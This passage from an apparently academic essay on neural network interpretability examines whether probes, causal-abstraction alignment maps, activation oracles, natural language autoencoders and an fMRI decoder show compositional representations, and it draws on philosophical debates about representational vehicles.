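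A network can meet these criteria for a composite concept without meeting them for its parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task in which someone sees two shapes and two faces. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. They describe two circuits that solve it. The first works out whether the shapes match and whether the faces match, then compares the two results. The second also works out whether the shapes match, but computes the answer separately, directly from all four pictures. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the second circuit has these internal values:

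| Input | "Shapes match" unit | "Answer" unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes match, faces match | 1 | 1 |
| Shapes match, faces differ | 1 | 0 |
| Shapes differ, faces match | 0 | 0 |
| Shapes differ, faces differ | 0 | 1 |

A decoder can recover whether the faces match from these values, because the faces match exactly when the two units are equal. It could then print a correct chain of reasoning, such as "The shapes match and the faces differ, so the answer is no." But the circuit doesn't compute its answer this way. If we scramble the "shapes match" unit, the decoder can no longer recover either part, yet every answer stays the same. The second circuit carries information about both parts but uses only their composite, which the "answer" unit represents.

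In the first circuit, the parts meet all three criteria. If both faces are smiling and we set the "faces match" unit to 0, the circuit misrepresents the faces and gives the wrong answer.

Lovering and Pavlick, in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, applied similar tests to image models in 2022. Each of their 18 image classes combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and a clean or fuzzy outline. Linear probes could recognise these parts in classes the probes had not been trained on, and removing the direction for one part left the others readable. But the models failed the causal test, which required that removing a part reduce classification accuracy to chance whenever the class depended on that part.

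The failure is hard to interpret. The researchers removed only one direction for each concept, so other traces of it may have remained. They had also trained the linear classifier that named the classes, so for the ready-made image models the test partly measured how one decoder affected another. Lovering and Pavlick thought newer methods of removing a concept would probably give different results. The DISCOVER edits that swapped one subject for another in GPT-OSS are a stronger test of a part's role, because the language model itself produced the output.

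### The features behind a probe's score

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, traced what produces a linear probe's score in two small language models. They replaced the models' MLPs with a transcoder, a trained substitute that rebuilds the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active features. This let them trace how much each feature contributed to a chosen target. For every prompt, they made one graph of the features contributing to the next token's score, which is the usual target, and another for the probe's score.

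A prompt might quote an abusive message from a harassment report, for instance, and the model might continue with the harmless word "removed". The output graph explains why the model chose "removed", and the probe graph explains why a toxicity probe gave a high score. The researchers then removed groups of features. These are the results for toxicity at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Features removed | Approximate number | Probe score | Next token changed |
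|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.5 | 0% |
| In the probe graph only | 190 | 41.3 | 0% |
| In the output graph only | 347 | 101.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 166 | 36.5 | 38% |

Between 46% and 60% of the features in the probe graph, depending on the concept, were also in the output graph, so Palit and colleagues go too far in concluding that the features behind the probe's score and those behind the output are largely separate. For toxicity, removing the shared features lowered the probe's score slightly more than removing the larger probe-only group. The clean separation holds only for features that appear in one graph, and it is partly a result of the method. Each graph includes only the features that account for most of the effect on its target, so the traced effect of a probe-only feature on the next token was already small.

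Even so, the result shows that a large part of a probe's score can depend on information that the model does not use for its next word. That information fails Harding's test of use for this task. The researchers checked only whether the most likely next token changed, so the model could still use the information later in the text. The separation was also weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features changed the next token in 25% of cases.

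The graphs also raise doubts about whether the model has the concept the probe is named after. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, which suggests it detects the type of text. For a probe that distinguished questions requiring reasoning from simple factual ones, one feature in the graphs responded to choices such as "formal or casual". A probe can combine clues like these into a useful score for "reasoning" even if no single part of the network corresponds to that concept.

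### Aligning a network with an algorithm

Researchers can also test a whole procedure by checking whether a network and an algorithm respond to interventions in the same way. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use the example "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person introduced first or second. A typical test has three steps:

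1. Run the network on this sentence and on another sentence in which the first person is the giver.
2. Use an invertible function, the alignment map, to rewrite both activation vectors in new coordinates. Copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from the second vector into the first.
3. Convert the edited vector back, let the network finish, and check whether it now answers "Kristi", as the algorithm would.

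Researchers train the map to make such swaps succeed, then measure its accuracy on held-out examples. Many use only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
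- Every layer gives different inputs different vectors.
- At every layer, there is some vector that would produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The map can achieve this by acting as a lookup table. Because every input has its own vector, the map can identify the input and output whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. A swap then creates a combination of coordinates that need not belong to any real input, so the map can convert it into any unused vector, including one that makes the network answer "Kristi". In that case the map determines which answer the network produces.

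The experiments went further than the theorem, because alignment succeeded even for networks that could not solve the task. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned to complete the sentences correctly. But when the map was a neural network, alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. An untrained network has not learned to track who is giving something to whom, so the structure in this case must come from the map.

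One reply is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, a linear map came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and the map's accuracy during training roughly followed the model's. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but cannot justify the restriction in general. A linear map would also miss the symbols in an onion code, which some small recurrent networks use. Hewitt and Liang raised the same problem for probes with their control tasks, since a decoder with few restrictions can compute the answer itself, while one with too many can miss an answer that the network encodes.

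Geiger and colleagues give a different reply, which the two circuits for shapes and faces can illustrate. An invertible change of variables turns the second circuit's internal values into the first's. But to make the second circuit behave as if the shapes matched, we would have to set its "shapes match" unit to 1 and replace its rule for computing the answer with one that uses only the faces. They accept that the second circuit implements the first in a minimal sense, because we can use the mapping to control it, but they think the mapping may be a poor explanation of how the second circuit works.

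In their view, a good explanation should predict what happens with new inputs. If a child solves the task by comparing the shapes, comparing the faces and then comparing the results, we would expect the child to solve it when arrows replace the faces, as long as the child can tell up from down. A mapping that only fits the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Sutter's team ran a test of this kind on the alignment maps for names, and a map trained on some names had low accuracy on others.

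This reply seems right, but it makes the question partly one of degree, because a mapping can work on some new inputs and fail on others. It also doesn't fully answer a problem with linear maps. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions so that they look like one concept.

Suppose a network has one coordinate for the subject's gender (−1 for a man, 1 for a woman) and one for the verb (−1 for "is", 1 for "are"). Sentences about one man have the vector (−1, −1) and sentences about one woman have (1, −1). The network chooses the verb from the second coordinate alone. Now let the alignment map replace the second coordinate with the second minus the first:

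1. The man's vector becomes (−1, 0) and the woman's becomes (1, −2).
2. Copying the first coordinate from the woman's vector into the man's gives (1, 0).
3. Converting back means adding the first coordinate to the second, which gives (1, 1), so the network says "are".

The map created the connection between a woman and a plural verb that the edit seems to reveal in the network. No English sentence follows a rule linking the two, and gender does not affect which verb the network produces.

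Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map for Pythia 1B. They then examined a more plausible case, carrying a one in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64, the final digits add up to 11, so we carry a one to the tens. If we copy "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should change from 91 to 81. In Llama 3.1 8B, rotating the coordinates was not enough to make such edits reliable, but adding a linear transformation of just two coordinates was.

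When the researchers deleted the plane that the successful map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random planes left it at about 99.1%. The model's addition therefore doesn't seem to depend on this plane, although language models can sometimes compensate for damage. In the same plane, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by 10. For subject-verb agreement, the corresponding directions could line up.

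If researchers trained an edit to produce the intended output, its success is therefore not enough to show that the network uses the concept. This is less of a problem for the DISCOVER edits, because McCoy and colleagues fitted their code to the activations, not to the desired answers. The 2026 paper *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* similarly argues that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this may not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

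### Decoders that write descriptions

A language model can contribute more to its own output than any other decoder. In LatentQA, researchers train one language model to take another's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use this method with a wide range of training data. They run a model on a prompt, save some of its activations, and insert them into a prompt for the trained decoder, called the oracle, with a question such as what the model's goal is. The oracle answers in ordinary language.

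Activation oracles can work without an additive or role-filler code, as long as they can learn to interpret the activations, perhaps through many nonlinear steps. This flexibility makes them useful, but it also means that a correct answer is little evidence of how the activations are organised. The oracle has also learned to write English, so its sentences will be grammatical however the activations are organised.

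There is good evidence that the answers can depend on the activations. Karvonen and Chua found that oracles could recover information that further training had added to a model, such as facts about a person, even when the input text did not mention it. The oracles had never trained on activations from models modified this way. An oracle that relied only on the text could not have recovered this information.

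Other tests do not rule out that the decoder supplies the structure itself. The 2025 paper *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* compared a decoder's descriptions of activations with what the same decoder could work out from the original input text. On some tasks from earlier studies, the activations seemed to add nothing. If the text is "Cats chase dogs" and the question is which animal does the chasing, the decoder can answer correctly by recovering the words and parsing the sentence again. A better test would use questions about something that the network has computed but that the decoder can't infer from the words.

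Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, use a different training method that doesn't need labelled examples. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes them as a verbaliser, which turns an activation vector into a description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. Training the two together rewards descriptions that preserve the information needed to rebuild the vector. Researchers can also measure how much of the original vector a description retains.

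However, the description may help to rebuild the vector without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a text has enough information to recreate the activation. For example, suppose a verbaliser and a reconstructor share the numbered list of sentences about cats and dogs. The verbaliser could write "2" and the reconstructor could return exactly the right vector, although "2" doesn't explain what the vector represents. A fluent sentence could also identify the vector without explaining it.

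*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the decoded structure belongs to the network or to the decoder, using activations from 40 conversations. Each description was scored by how well a model could reconstruct the activation from it. The true description scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. In a separate test, the scoring model used a description to pick the right activation out of 40 and succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

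The true description won far fewer comparisons, only 56% to 64%, when the rival was a fluent version of it with one, two or four false claims. Chance is 50%. So a description can identify its activation almost perfectly even though the score hardly distinguishes its true claims from false ones. This is especially worrying for relations, because changing "cats chase dogs" to "dogs chase cats" keeps the same concepts and may barely affect the reconstruction.

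*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the reward. The usual reconstructor returns a single vector. Suppose one description fits activations at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1). For both descriptions, the best single guess is (0, 0) and the average squared error is 1, so the reward does not favor the correct one. The paper's alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. In tests on three families of language models, it slowed the growth of confabulation during training and kept the gains in usefulness. Flow-NLA makes descriptions more reliable, but it does not test whether the network's own representation has the same structure as the sentence describing it.

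A simple control swaps the activations while keeping the decoder and its possible answers fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* does this for a decoder that ranks multi-token names and phrases, which the logit lens can't read as a whole. If the ranking changes with the activations, the decoder's own biases cannot fully explain the ranking. To test for composition, one could swap just the part of the vector that should encode the subject and check that only the subject of the description changes.

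### A compositional decoder for brain scans

A decoder can have compositional structure by design, and this can improve its accuracy. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Decoding of Neural Activity*, built one called NEURONA for functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow related to brain activity. It answers questions about what people were looking at in the scanner, such as "Is there a person holding a baseball bat?" The system first turns the question into the expression

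holding(person, baseball bat).

NEURONA then divides the brain into regions, 17 networks in the main version. For each object, such as a person, a small module scores how strongly every region supports that concept. For each relation, such as holding, another module scores pairs of regions. NEURONA combines the scores according to the expression and returns an answer. It is trained only on whether its answers are right, without labels for which regions matter for which concept.

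Wang and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores. One scored a relation from single regions, another used pairs of regions, and others added the scores for the subject, the object or both. Including the subject and object greatly improved accuracy, and NEURONA also did better than other decoders on questions it had not seen in training. They conclude that a relation is easier to decode with the help of its subject and object.

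This is a useful result about decoding, but it doesn't establish that the brain combines the concepts in the same way. The question supplies the relation and its arguments, and the program supplies the rule for combining them, so the brain activity needs to provide only some evidence about each. If the activity shows that someone has seen a person and a baseball bat, "holding" is a reasonable guess, because people in photographs often hold bats. Adding the scores for the objects could therefore help even if the activity contained no separate information about holding.

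The formula for the version that uses both arguments also does not depend on their order. It adds the scores for the relation, the subject and the object, so swapping the subject and object leaves the total unchanged, as in the plain additive code. NEURONA has another formula, for choosing a relation from a list, that does depend on the order. A more direct test would use pictures with the same objects in reversed roles, such as a cat chasing a dog and a dog chasing a cat. Decoding the roles correctly would show that the brain activity carries information about who chases whom. Researchers would still need to intervene on that activity to show that the brain uses this information.

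### Whether vehicles can be found before their contents

All of these tests start with a concept and look for the activity that carries it. Some philosophers think there is no other way to find a vehicle, which would make it difficult to ask whether the vehicle has parts of its own. In *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), Frances Egan holds that vehicles are real physical structures that take part in computations. She treats the claim that one of them is about a cat as a pragmatic gloss, which scientists add because it helps them relate the computation to the world. The gloss is not part of the scientific theory itself.

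Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists can't identify the vehicles without assigning contents. Experimenters look for signals that correlate with something they care about, such as a feature of an image, and provisionally treat those signals as representing it. They then revise their view of the content and the vehicle together. For example, they might shift from single cells to a whole population, or from how often neurons fire to when they fire. Mace and Roskies therefore suspect that Egan must be either pragmatic about both vehicles and contents or realist about both.

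Part of this is easier in artificial networks, because researchers know every activation and weight. They still have to decide which directions or regions in activation space count as vehicles, usually with contents in mind. McCoy and colleagues chose words and grammatical roles before they fitted vectors to them. If researchers would have found matching parts whatever contents they chose, we would learn nothing about the network from the match.

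But how researchers find a vehicle need not determine what they find. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might describe the brain's activity in purely causal terms, though they think an account of the science should not ignore how researchers reached it. A search that begins with contents can also fail, as DISCOVER did with unseen pairs in arithmetic. So Mace and Roskies's objection seems stronger against the claim that vehicles are easy to identify than against the claim that they are real.

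In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory calls a format analogue if relations between vehicles mirror relations between the things they represent, as on a map. Mallory holds that the relations between vehicles represent something only if the network itself has operations that exploit them. In the Othello model, for example, the vectors that the probe learned for neighbouring squares tend to be similar. On Mallory's view, that similarity would represent the layout of the board only if some later computation in the network used it.

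Attention modules compute a weighted product of the vectors at two positions in a text. This product depends on how the vectors are related, and it affects how much one position draws on the other. The decoder of Feng and colleagues multiplies binding vectors to determine who lives where. If an attention module also multiplies these vectors when the model answers a question, then the match between them plays a role in the network as well as in the decoder.

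Mallory thinks recurrent networks lack this ability because they compress their input into a single vector and have no operation that compares the vectors for separate items. That may be true of relations between separate vectors, but the onion code suggests that recurrent networks are less limited with relations within one vector, because the networks that used this code relied on the relative sizes of the symbols to repeat them in the right order.
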